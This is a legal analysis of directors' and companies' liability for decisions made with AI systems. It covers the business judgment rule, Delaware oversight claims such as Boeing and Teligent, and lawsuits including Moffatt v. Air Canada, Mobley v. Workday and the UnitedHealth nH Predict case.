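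In their example, a company assigns its staff using a system trained on past performance. The system gradually moves people from rural areas to cities, and profits rise. Nobody asks who is losing out until a parliamentary inquiry finds a pattern of exclusion. The directors then can't explain how the system's parameters were set or what values they reflected. The directors never decided to abandon rural areas, so a court would have no judgment of theirs on that question to defer to.

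In their paper, Montagnani and Passador say that they propose no new duties and do not want to erode the business judgment rule. They expect the EU AI Act, which regulates companies' AI systems but not their boards, to influence what judges look for when applying existing duties. Press coverage has made the proposal sound more radical than it is. Board Agenda reported in January 2026 that the two professors wanted the rule modified, and quoted a blog post in which they proposed a "BJR 2.0" that would protect only directors who can demonstrate "informed stewardship".

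Even so, the paper goes beyond this modest aim in places. It describes deference as increasingly conditional on independent expertise, internal protocols and audit trails. No court appears to have made these conditions for using AI, so this is better read as a prediction.

The distinction between informing and replacing judgment is also difficult to apply. Suppose two boards receive the same excellent forecast and approve the purchase without changing anything, one after three hours of debate and the other after five minutes. Langenbucher expects that the line between an AI preparing a decision and the board making it will often look artificial. Written records don't settle the matter either, because an AI system could easily write minutes full of doubts that no director expressed. Montagnani and Passador themselves warn that oversight could turn into what the accounting scholar Michael Power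 called "rituals of verification".

A court could instead look at whether, before the failure, the directors had ever rejected or changed a recommendation, recorded disagreement with the system, or had a procedure for handling strange results. The last two are among Montagnani and Passador's suggestions. This evidence would be imperfect, because a board with a very good system would rarely have reason to overrule it, but the evidence would be harder to invent afterwards than a set of minutes.

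The paper also discusses the vendor's interests. In the *Del Monte* case of 2011, a Delaware court criticised directors for relying on financial advisers with a conflict of interest without questioning them properly. Montagnani and Passador think courts may come to expect similar care with AI systems. For example, if a property company used valuation software from a firm that earned a commission on the company's property purchases, the directors would have good reason to ask who had chosen the model's settings.

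How closely a director has to question an AI model's output may depend on her own knowledge and experience. Under section 174 of Britain's Companies Act, courts measure directors both against a reasonably diligent person and against what they themselves know and have done. A director whom the company recruited for her expertise in AI would therefore have to question the output more closely than her colleagues would.

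### Whether ignoring AI could be careless

Directors might also be faulted for not using AI. Helleringer and Möslein (2025), in *AI & The Business Judgment Rule*, point out that the rule protects only directors who inform themselves, and AI systems can analyse far more data than people can. As these systems become cheaper, more accurate and more common, directors will find it harder to justify doing without them. Helleringer and Möslein call this expected duty the "AI judgment rule", and suggest that courts might even want directors to use AI to correct their known biases. Montagnani and Passador also think failing to adopt AI could become a breach of duty in industries where it is standard.

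The evidence Helleringer and Möslein offer is thin. Their main example is the Coca-Cola Company, which they say reported a 189% rise in sales from data-driven marketing decisions. That figure can't refer to the whole company, because its total sales did not rise that much. Marketing also differs from most board decisions, because a company can run thousands of advertisements and see which ones work.

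Forecasting contests in 2026 provide better evidence. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in September's Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. No AI had won it before. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

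These results weaken a limit that Helleringer and Möslein placed on their own argument. They wrote that predictions mean little when there is no relevant data and the past offers little guidance, such as for unprecedented geopolitical events. Contests like these often include questions about news events with no close precedent, and the machines now do as well as professionals.

But a board's questions usually differ from contest questions, which have a clear answer within months and can mostly be forecast from public information. A board may wait years to learn whether an acquisition paid off, and the result depends on private contracts and on how well the buyer runs the business. The bots were also built for forecasting, so their results may not apply to a chief executive's single conversation with a chatbot. Professional forecasters did equally well, so a board that paid for their forecasts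 instead would be no worse informed.

The contests therefore support a narrow version of the duty. If a purchase depends on whether a government will impose a tariff by June, and the board could have had a professional-quality forecast for very little money, the board should have a reason for not getting one. The contests give much less support for requiring directors to ask AI whether to make the purchase.

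Such a duty would also expose directors to judgment in hindsight. After the thermostat company failed, a shareholder could describe the purchase to an AI system and show the court its warning. That system might be better than the one the directors had, or it might have learned about the bankruptcy from its training data. The court would have to establish what a system available at the time would have predicted from the information the directors could have given it. Helleringer and Möslein offer directors some protection, since they accept that a board may weigh the cost of more information against its value, but they add that courts can review how the board weighed them.

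A director who has to consult AI may also feel that she has to follow its advice, as the mock jurors' treatment of radiologists suggests. Helleringer and Möslein cite studies in which people tended to rely fully on AI advice, especially on questions with many numbers, and recommend training for directors. A duty to consult AI does not require a director to follow it, but she would be wise to record her reasons for rejecting a forecast.

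In Delaware the duty would rarely cost directors money, because most charters would excuse the carelessness. It could matter more in Germany, where managers have to prove that their information was adequate. Langenbucher reports that German courts have at times required managers to collect all the information available. A manager there might one day have to explain not consulting an AI system.

### Understanding the adviser or knowing its record

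These proposals rest on different views of what makes it reasonable to rely on an adviser who knows more than you do. Langenbucher, Montagnani and Passador mostly look at whether directors can understand and challenge the advice, while Helleringer and Möslein give more weight to how well the AI performs. The positions overlap, since Langenbucher lets the drug company rely on AlphaFold if its results are reliable enough. ISION requires some of both, because an adviser's professional qualification is a rough substitute for a track record and directors need some understanding to check whether the advice is plausible.

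When a company makes the same kind of decision many times, a track record is a better guide than a director's opinion of the model's reasoning. A bank that has made 50,000 loans with a model can see how many borrowers repaid. The bank would still have to test separately whether the model discriminated, because the repayment record would not show that.

Boards, however, tend to face rare decisions. Suppose a system gives each of twenty acquisitions an 80% chance of success, and sixteen succeed. The result matches the forecast exactly, but if the true chance were only 65%, at least sixteen would still succeed about 12% of the time. Few companies make twenty comparable acquisitions, and the vendor will probably have replaced the model long before the results are known.

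Directors can't learn from a system's record, however good, whether it lacked an important fact in the case before them. The best forecaster in the world would have gotten the thermostat forecast just as wrong without seeing the contracts. For a decision like this, directors need to understand what the forecast assumes, which they can do without understanding how the model works.

If that is right, courts could keep the business judgment rule as it is and ask what the directors knew about an AI forecast's assumptions and why they thought the system was good at this kind of prediction. A strong answer to one question could partly make up for a weak answer to the other. The appliance maker's directors would have had no good answer to either.

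## When an AI system fails under the board's supervision

A company that runs an AI system every day may get thousands of results from it that no director sees. Harm can build up without the board making any decision like the appliance maker's decision to buy the thermostat company. Shareholders who want the directors to pay for that harm therefore have to argue that the directors failed to supervise the system.

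Delaware judges treat a board's failure to supervise as a separate kind of claim. In 1963 the state's Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion did not have to run a "corporate system of espionage" to find wrongdoing. Chancellor William Allen revisited that ruling in 1996, in a case about Caremark, a company whose employees had allegedly broken a federal law on payments for referrals. Chandler (2009) recounts in *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* how Allen distinguished bad decisions from an "unconsidered failure of the board to act" when proper attention might have prevented a loss. Lawyers still call suits over such failures Caremark claims.

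### What counts as a failure to watch

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. The bank AmSouth had paid about $50 million in fines and penalties over alleged breaches of federal anti-money-laundering rules, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Stone et al. v. Ritter et al* (2006). The court upheld the dismissal of a suit against fifteen current and former directors, but it set out when directors would be liable. They must either have "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system, or have set one up and then consciously failed to monitor what it covered. In both cases they must have known they were not doing their job.

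Such knowing neglect is bad faith, which breaches the duty of loyalty, so an exculpation clause does not cover it. This makes the claim attractive to shareholders, but Allen called it "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. Suppose a report tells the board that an AI system illegally rejects one loan application in ten. If a director skims the report and misses the figure, the exculpation clause covers her carelessness. If she understands the figure and lets the system run anyway, she has acted in bad faith. The system treats applicants the same way in both cases, so a shareholder has to find evidence of what she knew.

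In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court made it harder for boards to leave the most important risks to management. The ice cream maker Blue Bell had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, and its chief executive and the executive in charge of its plants regularly reported to the board. The Court of Chancery thought this was enough to defeat the claim, but the Supreme Court disagreed because the board heard about food safety only when management chose to raise it. McCormick (2025), in *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner*, reads the case as requiring a good-faith effort to set up a reasonable reporting system for the company's "central compliance risks". She notes that these may include more than the "mission critical" risks that lawyers usually mention.

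In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery confirmed that officers also have an oversight duty, usually limited to their own area. For example, the finance chief, not the head of sales, has to set up reporting on the company's finances. An officer who sees a serious warning must deal with it or report it to a more senior officer or the board. For an AI system, this duty most likely falls on the officer whose department uses it.

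Officers also have to act in bad faith before they are liable for poor oversight, as McCormick held when she dismissed a claim of gross negligence. The odd result is that the appliance maker's finance chief could owe damages for a grossly negligent forecast, but an officer who was just as negligent in supervising a model would not.

### Losing money and breaking the law

Citigroup lost billions of dollars on American subprime mortgages, including an $18.1 billion write-down for the last quarter of 2007. Shareholders said the directors had ignored warnings dating back to May 2005, when the economist Paul Krugman wrote that the housing market looked like a bubble. After that, lenders went bankrupt and rating agencies downgraded mortgage bonds.

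Chandler dismissed the oversight claims. The warnings showed that the market was getting worse, but not that anyone at Citigroup was doing anything wrong. The board also had a risk committee, which met 23 times in two years. Chandler's main reason was that judges can rarely tell afterwards whether directors misjudged a risk or were unlucky. If shareholders could relabel a bad investment as poor oversight, the business judgment rule would give directors very little protection. He let one claim continue, over the pay and benefits the board had granted the departing chief executive.

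Will (2026), in *Marchner v. Riley*, applied the same reasoning to a single investment. The financial firm B. Riley helped take Franchise Group private in 2023 and later wrote off about $490 million. According to the shareholder who sued, the board discussed the deal for just over an hour using projections from January. Three days earlier, Franchise Group had sent B. Riley new projections that cut its expected earnings by nearly 30%. Months after the deal closed, the head of Franchise Group was implicated in a fraud at a different firm.

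Will held that credit and valuation were ordinary business risks. She also rejected the argument that the directors should have known more, because bad faith requires actual knowledge. At most they had researched the investment carelessly, which the charter excused. They also had no duty to monitor whether another company obeyed the law.

Financial losses from an AI model will rarely be enough to support an oversight claim against the board. An algorithm that overpays for thousands of houses is a business risk, however large the loss, but if it offers some sellers less because of their race, it breaks the law, even if doing so is profitable. Safety failures usually count as legal failures rather than business risks because regulators set safety rules.

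Will's point about other companies may also limit what directors must find out about AI vendors. They probably don't have to discover that a vendor trained its model on stolen data. But when the model makes decisions about their own company's customers, its errors are the company's compliance problem.

### Boeing and Teligent

The cases against the leaders of Boeing and Teligent show how much oversight claims depend on what information reaches the board. After a 737 MAX crashed in 2018, Boeing's directors discussed the crash but decided against an internal investigation. A second 737 MAX crashed in 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), the Court of Chancery allowed an oversight claim against the directors to go ahead. The company received $237.5 million in the settlement, and the board set up a committee for aerospace safety.

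In January 2024, a panel called a door plug flew off another 737 MAX at 15,000 feet, and eight people had minor injuries. Workers had removed four bolts to repair some rivets, never put the bolts back, and made no record of removing them. Shareholders sued again, and 95 pages of their complaint covered reports to the board that they described as "red flags", the courts' term for warnings that directors cannot honestly ignore.

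Zurn (2026) dismissed *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* on 13 August 2026. The safety committee had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and the full board had discussed airplane safety at every meeting. A red flag has to warn of trouble similar to what later happened and make the need to act obvious. Many of the reports concerned business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce. Others dealt with problems that the shareholders had not connected to the door plug, such as debris left inside aircraft.

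The most debatable part of the ruling concerns "stamping", in which workers certify that they have completed a step. The board learned that the number of false or mistaken stamps had stayed steady from 2021 to 2023 despite the company's efforts to reduce it. Zurn did not regard this as a red flag, because management was training staff and looking for causes. A shareholder could reasonably argue that directors should step in after two years without progress, but a board that waits too long for a fix it honestly believes in is only careless.

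Teligent, a New Jersey maker of generic creams and injectable drugs, had almost nothing comparable to Boeing's reports. Between 2016 and 2021, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent it nine letters about its manufacturing and testing. No board committee was responsible for complying with FDA rules, and the minutes of 30 audit committee meetings never mention them. After the first inspection, the chief executive suggested including a slide to tell the board about it. The chief scientific officer, Stephen Richardson, advised against this, and the slides for that meeting did not mention the inspection. Before a later inspection, the chief executive wrote that he would almost prefer to "drywall off" part of a facility. Teligent went bankrupt in October 2021.

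These facts come from the complaint, which McCormick had to accept as true when she ruled on it in September 2025. She allowed the claim that the directors had no reporting system, calling the situation "about as close to an utter failure as it gets", but dismissed the claim that they had ignored red flags. Managers had decided what to tell the board and how to present it, so the directors may never have understood how serious the letters were. The chief executive and Richardson had known, and she also allowed the claim that they failed to pass on the warnings.

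On 21 August 2026, eight days after the Boeing ruling, McCormick (2026) refused to let the defendants in *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner* seek judgment without a trial, except on whether some claims were filed too late. The defendants say the documents show they did have a reporting system. No court has found any of them liable.

The cases also differed in who was suing. Boeing's shareholders had to get past the demand requirement, which also protected the company's officers because it let the directors decide whether to sue them. At Teligent, an administrator appointed by the bankruptcy court was bringing the company's own claim, so he could skip that requirement and use managers' emails.

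### An insurer's claims model

A hypothetical home insurer, listed on the stock exchange, receives 400,000 claims a year. An AI model recommends rejecting 60,000 of them, and the staff almost always agree. Some of the rejected claims are valid. Deciding claims is the insurer's main business, and American states regulate how insurers do it, so the board needs its own reports on the model.

The problem won't show up in the financial reports, because every wrongful rejection saves money. Appeals are also a poor guide. Suppose 1,800 customers appeal and 1,260 of them win. Counting only those 1,260 would miss the wrongly rejected customers who didn't appeal. Applying the 70% success rate to all 60,000 rejections would give 42,000 errors, which is probably far too many, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

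A better method is to have experienced staff re-decide a random sample of the rejected claims without seeing the model's answer. If 60 out of 500 were valid, the error rate is 12%, or about 7,200 claims a year. Because this is an estimate from a sample, the true number is probably between 5,500 and 8,900. At an average of $9,000 per claim, the insurer is keeping about $65 million a year that it owes its customers.

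The board would need several kinds of report, on a fixed schedule that management cannot skip:

| Report | What it tells the board | When it becomes a serious warning |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat decisions on a random sample of rejections | How often the model is wrong | The error rate stays high after management says it has fixed the model |
| Appeals by type of damage | Where the errors are concentrated | Customers with the same kind of damage keep winning |
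| Letters from regulators, and lawsuits | Whether the rejections may be illegal | A regulator finds that they break the law |
| Changes to the model or its settings | What might explain a rise in rejections | Rejections jump after an update and nobody can say why |

Suppose the board first sees the 12% figure in March, and the head of claims says the vendor will retrain the model by June. If the directors accept this and ask for new figures, they are in much the same position as Boeing's board. In October the error rate is 13%, and the state's insurance regulator writes that the rejections are illegal. The directors now have to respond, perhaps by having people review every rejection or by switching the model off. A court would not ask whether they chose the best remedy, as long as they honestly tried to stop the violations.

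If the insurer's directors keep the model unchanged because it saves $65 million, they are choosing to break the law for profit. Zurn contrasts Boeing with an earlier case about the coal company Massey Energy, whose chief executive had allegedly flouted mine safety laws to cut costs. The insurer's directors would look more like Massey's than Boeing's. But if the only warning had been that the model leaked customers' addresses, it would probably not count, because leaking addresses has little to do with rejecting valid claims.

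Shareholders often begin by inspecting the board's records under section 220 of Delaware's company law, as they did at Boeing and B. Riley. A court would then examine what the directors had learned and how they responded. *Operational AI Washing* (Coleman, King and Janvier, 2026) recommends naming the responsible committee in its charter and specifying in writing which findings must go to the full board. It also contrasts a minutes entry recording only that the technology chief gave an update and the board took no action with one recording that directors asked about a backlog in testing an underwriting model and wanted written answers within 30 days.

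The second entry helps the directors only if they follow it up. If no answers arrive and nobody asks again, the minutes prove that the directors knew of a problem and either forgot it or decided not to pursue it.

The head of claims may be at greater legal risk than the directors. If she knew about the regulator's letter and left it out of her slides, her position would resemble Richardson's at Teligent. As long as the insurer stays solvent, though, its board would probably decide whether to sue her.

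### When AI does the watching

A board can also use AI to monitor the company. Suppose the insurer's staff decide the claims, and an AI system reads their decisions and customers' complaints to find unlawful rejections but misses most of them.

Directors would probably not be liable just because an AI system failed to warn them of a problem. The law professor Pierluigi Matera argues in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that a board cannot consciously disregard a warning that never appeared. He thinks courts should instead look for signs that the monitoring was failing. For example, the system's alerts might fall from 400 a month to 40 while complaints to the regulator double. Directors who see only the drop in alerts may think the staff have improved. If they see both changes and do nothing, a court might infer that they deliberately ignored the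 problem.

Directors could test the system by adding 100 rejections they know to be unlawful and counting how many it finds. Boeing did something similar in its factories, hiding objects in aircraft to see whether inspectors would notice them.

The outcome is less clear if the board buys a monitoring system and never checks whether it works. McCormick wrote that a court must look for some sign that a system is effective, not just that it exists. Will wrote that a flawed or ineffective system does not prove an utter failure to monitor. The two statements are compatible if effectiveness matters only as evidence of effort. A board that tested its system every year made an effort even if it was wrong about the results, but one that signed the vendor's contract and never discussed the system again made very little.

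If the head of claims decides how suspicious a case must be before the system reports it, the board hears only what management wants it to hear, which was the fault in *Marchand*. The directors would need to approve that threshold themselves or have someone outside her department do it.

Automated monitoring could create an accountability gap even if everyone is honest. The head of claims trusts the system, the board trusts her, and nobody knows that claims are being rejected unlawfully. Liability for failed oversight depends on what a person knew, so a shareholder may be unable to recover anything from her or the directors.

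### Whether AI makes these suits easier to win

AI systems can record every alert and every change to their settings, which may give shareholders more evidence. Matera argues that AI changes how people prove good or bad faith but not the legal standard. Coleman and colleagues expect Delaware courts to apply their existing rules unchanged, but they found no final Delaware decision applying them to AI as of June 2026.

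More records do not necessarily prove that directors knew more. A log can show that a system raised an alert on 4 May, but a shareholder still has to show that a director saw and understood it. If the warning was on page 212 of the board papers and the director read only an AI summary that left it out, she was careless, but her ignorance would protect her from an oversight claim. In that respect, AI could make these suits harder to win.

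The recent trend in the courts doesn't favour shareholders either. For some years Delaware judges had seemed more receptive to oversight claims, according to *Duty of Oversight* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (2026) suggested that the second Boeing case could expand liability, but the ruling went the other way. Yim, Cohen and colleagues, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, say it may have narrowed the law. The law firm Skadden groups it with several recent rulings that defer to boards, at a time when other states are trying to attract Delaware's companies.

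AI is most likely to help shareholders' case against directors when a company depends on it to comply with the law and the board has arranged no reporting on it at all. Shareholders could then rely on *Marchand* without proving that the directors saw any particular warning, and the board's minutes would be enough to show that the reporting was missing. Detailed system logs would be more useful against the officers who ran the model, but shareholders can rarely get them before suing. Teligent's administrator had the managers' emails only because the company had gone bankrupt.

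## Claims by customers, workers and other outsiders

People outside the company, such as a sick customer or a rejected job applicant, normally sue the company itself, so they don't have to prove what a director saw or understood. The business judgment rule doesn't protect the company from these claims because it covers the duties directors owe to the company, not the company's duties to others.

In the invented dairy example, the model left a truck with a failing compressor off the inspection list. If a shareholder sues, the directors can argue that cutting inspections was an honest and informed decision that turned out badly. The customers who fell ill can ask a jury whether a reasonably careful dairy would have inspected the truck, and the directors' honesty is not a defense to that claim.

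American courts sometimes decide what is reasonable with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under the formula, a business is careless if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose inspecting every truck would cost the dairy an extra $200,000 a year and remove a 5% chance of an outbreak that does $10 million of harm. The expected harm is $500,000, so the dairy should have paid for the inspections, though a court hearing the shareholder's suit would not do this calculation.

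The usual reasons for leniency don't apply to claims by outsiders either. Shareholders chose to invest, profit when risks succeed and can spread their money over many companies, but a customer who drinks spoiled milk gains nothing from the dairy's savings on mechanics.

A company is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and trained them carefully. An AI system isn't an employee, so it is unclear whether this rule covers its errors. Claimants therefore usually rely on something the company itself did, such as using an unsafe system, breaking a promise or publishing a false statement.

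### The Air Canada chatbot

A Canadian case concerned a false statement by Air Canada's chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to the airline's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline offered reduced fares to bereaved relatives, and its chatbot answered that passengers who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer was wrong, and it linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow such requests after the trip. Moffatt bought both flights at full price and applied for a partial refund within a week. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't pay.

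Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Rivers called the argument remarkable and wrote that the airline was in effect calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Those words are his summary of the airline's position, though later reports often attribute them to the airline.

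He held that the chatbot was just part of the website, that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the website, and that customers had no reason to check one part against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees. He made two addition errors in his calculation, which together cost Moffatt C$20.

The ruling in Moffatt v. Air Canada has limited weight as a precedent. In a message to other legal academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem superficially. The ruling also left open whether a company could protect itself with a disclaimer. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal the relevant ones.

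### California's ban on blaming the AI

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), cited the Air Canada case in support of changing the law, as an example of a company trying to blame its AI. The committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with this defence, but the legislature ruled it out anyway.

The new law, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. The defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". If the dairy were in California, it couldn't defend itself by saying that the model had chosen which trucks to inspect.

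The dairy would keep its other defences. It could dispute causation by arguing that the compressor failed so suddenly that an inspection would have missed the problem. It could also argue that nobody could have foreseen the model's mistake, or that the vendor had hidden a known bug. A jury might then put 30% of the fault on the vendor, but it couldn't put any on the model, because the law allows evidence only about the fault of another "person or entity".

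California now bars companies from arguing that the model, not the company, caused the harm, but it still allows the similar defence that nobody could have foreseen what the model would do. A company that tested its system thoroughly may deserve that defence. One that never tested it shouldn't be able to use its ignorance as proof that the error was unforeseeable, and judges will have to tell the two apart.

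TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because they feared it would exclude evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The final text expressly allows all three. CITED, which supported the bill, acknowledged that it wouldn't make it any easier for plaintiffs to prove their cases.

Section 1714.46 probably doesn't affect a director's reliance defence. A director who relied in good faith on an AI forecast is arguing that she did her own job properly, not that the AI caused the loss by itself, and the section preserves "any other affirmative defense". American courts also generally apply the law of the state where a company is incorporated to disputes between the company, its directors and its shareholders. If shareholders sued the directors of a Delaware company in a California court, the court would normally use Delaware's rules on reliance.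 No court seems to have tested section 1714.46 in such a suit.

### Job applicants against Workday

When a company uses a vendor's system, each firm may say that the other made the decision. This is the central problem in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit in San Francisco. Derek Mobley says that companies using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 positions. He and the other plaintiffs sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its software discriminates by race, sex, age and disability.

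American discrimination laws mainly bind employers, so Workday argued that they didn't cover it. The court rejected the plaintiffs' claim that Workday was an employment agency, because it didn't recruit candidates. But according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court accepted that Workday could be the employers' "agent", because they had plausibly handed over to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) explains that the court did so partly to avoid a loophole in liability. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, supported the agent theory.

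Without vendor liability, an employer could say that it never saw the applicants the software removed, and the vendor could say that it never hired anyone. The employer would still be liable under existing law, but an applicant rejected by many employers would have to sue each of them instead of bringing one claim against the vendor that covers all the rejections.

In May 2025 the court let the age claim go forward as a nationwide collective action, which people over 40 can choose to join. Mobley had to clear only a "low bar" at this stage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In March 2026 Judge Rita Lin confirmed that job applicants, not only employees, can bring age claims based on disparate impact (HR Dive, 2026). Such a claim challenges a practice that looks neutral but excludes one group much more often than another.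 For example, a system might advance 20% of applicants under 40 and only 10% of those over 40, without using their ages.

Even with such a gap, the employer can generally defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* explains that plaintiffs can still win by showing that the employer refused a less harmful practice that would have worked as well. Age claims are harder to win because the employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

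Lin's latest major ruling, on 22 June 2026, mostly favoured the applicants. She held that California's discrimination law could apply to people outside the state seeking jobs elsewhere, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday replied that its tools assess only qualifications and make no hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

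No court has yet found that the software discriminates or that Workday must pay anyone. If the applicants win, Workday and its customers could each try to recover some of the cost from the other. Whether they succeed would depend largely on their contracts, which often cap what a vendor owes.

### Patients against UnitedHealth

The lawsuit over UnitedHealth's algorithm concerns the company's use of nH Predict, a tool built by its own subsidiary, naviHealth. The tool compares a patient with earlier ones to estimate how much care the patient will need after leaving hospital. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered his rehabilitation for about 19 days, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*.

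His estate and other patients sued in Minnesota. They allege that UnitedHealth used the algorithm instead of doctors to decide when to stop paying, and threatened to fire employees who departed from it. UnitedHealth denies this in its latest reply, the *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

The complaint's most famous figure is that patients overturned more than 90% of the denials they appealed. The figure covers only appealed denials, so it isn't the algorithm's error rate, though many people have since described it that way. Potter writes that, according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. As with the invented home insurer, those who appeal probably have stronger cases than the rest. UnitedHealth disputes the figure and says it seems to come from data on the whole market.

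Most of the patients' claims failed for a reason unrelated to AI. The patients have private Medicare plans, and federal Medicare law overrides state laws on the same subject. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota therefore dismissed five of the seven claims, including one for insurance bad faith. To decide that claim, Judge John Tunheim would have had to consider whether using nH Predict was reasonable, and federal rules already govern how insurers make coverage decisions.

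Two related contract claims survived. UnitedHealth said in its policy documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" made the coverage decisions. The court can compare that statement with what the company did without ruling on the algorithm's quality. A judge in Kentucky let similar claims against the insurer Humana proceed in August 2025, according to Mealey's.

The surviving claim gives patients a chance to recover money, but it depends on the policy's wording. If UnitedHealth had written that it might use software to decide, patients could have lost the same care and had no surviving claim. Other insurers can protect themselves by changing a sentence in their policies without changing the algorithm.

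The patients also have to put a value on the broken promise. Some paid up to $70,000 for care, according to the Star Tribune's account of the complaint in *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. One of their theories in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) is that every member overpaid, because a plan in which an algorithm decides is worth less than one in which doctors decide. On 1 September 2026 the court let UnitedHealth add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which can stop courts from second-guessing prices a company has filed with a regulator.

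The court has not certified a class or decided whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts. In May, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the patients until 31 December to seek certification and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. The court has since reopened parts of that timetable, so both dates may slip.

### What applies in the European Union

The European Union has written detailed rules for companies that use AI, but only some of them help an injured person to get compensation.

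| Rule | When it applies | What it means for someone who has been harmed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: banned uses | Since 2 February 2025 | A regulator can fine the company |
| AI Act: deployers' duties for most listed high-risk uses | From 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 | A regulator will be able to fine the company |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | To products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Compensation without proof that anyone was careless |
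| AI Liability Directive | Never, because the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 | It would have made carelessness easier to prove |

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring and dismissal, credit scoring, and the pricing of life and health insurance. It doesn't include a chatbot that advises a board on an acquisition. Deployers of high-risk systems will have to follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. They will also have to tell workers before using such a system on them. The high-risk rules won't apply to AI built into certain regulated products, such as lifts and toys, until August 2028.

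A large company that breaches its duties as a deployer under the EU AI Act can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. None of that money goes to the people the company harmed. They can complain to a regulator, but the Act itself gives them no right to damages.

The Product Liability Directive now expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. To claim under it, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that seems likely. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. It is aimed mainly at manufacturers, so the dairy's customers could use it more easily against the model's vendor than against the dairy. However,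 a deployer can become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the system.

The abandoned AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have filled part of this gap. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's carelessness had caused the AI's output. Someone suing a careless deployer now depends on each country's ordinary negligence law.

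People affected by an automated decision may also have a claim under the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions made solely by machines and allows compensation for breaches. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. The restrictions can therefore apply to a vendor that only supplies the score.

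### When an executive is personally liable

An executive can be liable to outsiders if she took part in the wrong that harmed them, even if she was acting on the company's behalf. Running the company isn't enough by itself to make her liable.

In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), the California Supreme Court let a condominium resident sue her association's directors personally. She had put up outdoor lights after a burglary. The board ordered her to remove them, and an intruder attacked her the night she switched them off. The court held that directors are liable if they authorised, directed or took part in the harmful conduct, or carelessly ignored a danger that they controlled and should have known about. The business judgment rule didn't protect these directors, because they owed her a duty of their own not to put her at unreasonable risk.

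Under this rule, the dairy's chief executive would probably not be liable just for approving the purchase of a model that seemed to work. She could be liable if mechanics told her the model was skipping dangerous trucks and she ordered them to follow it anyway. Delegating the choice of trucks to a model makes it harder to show that she directed the harm, but doing so gives her little protection once she knows of the danger.

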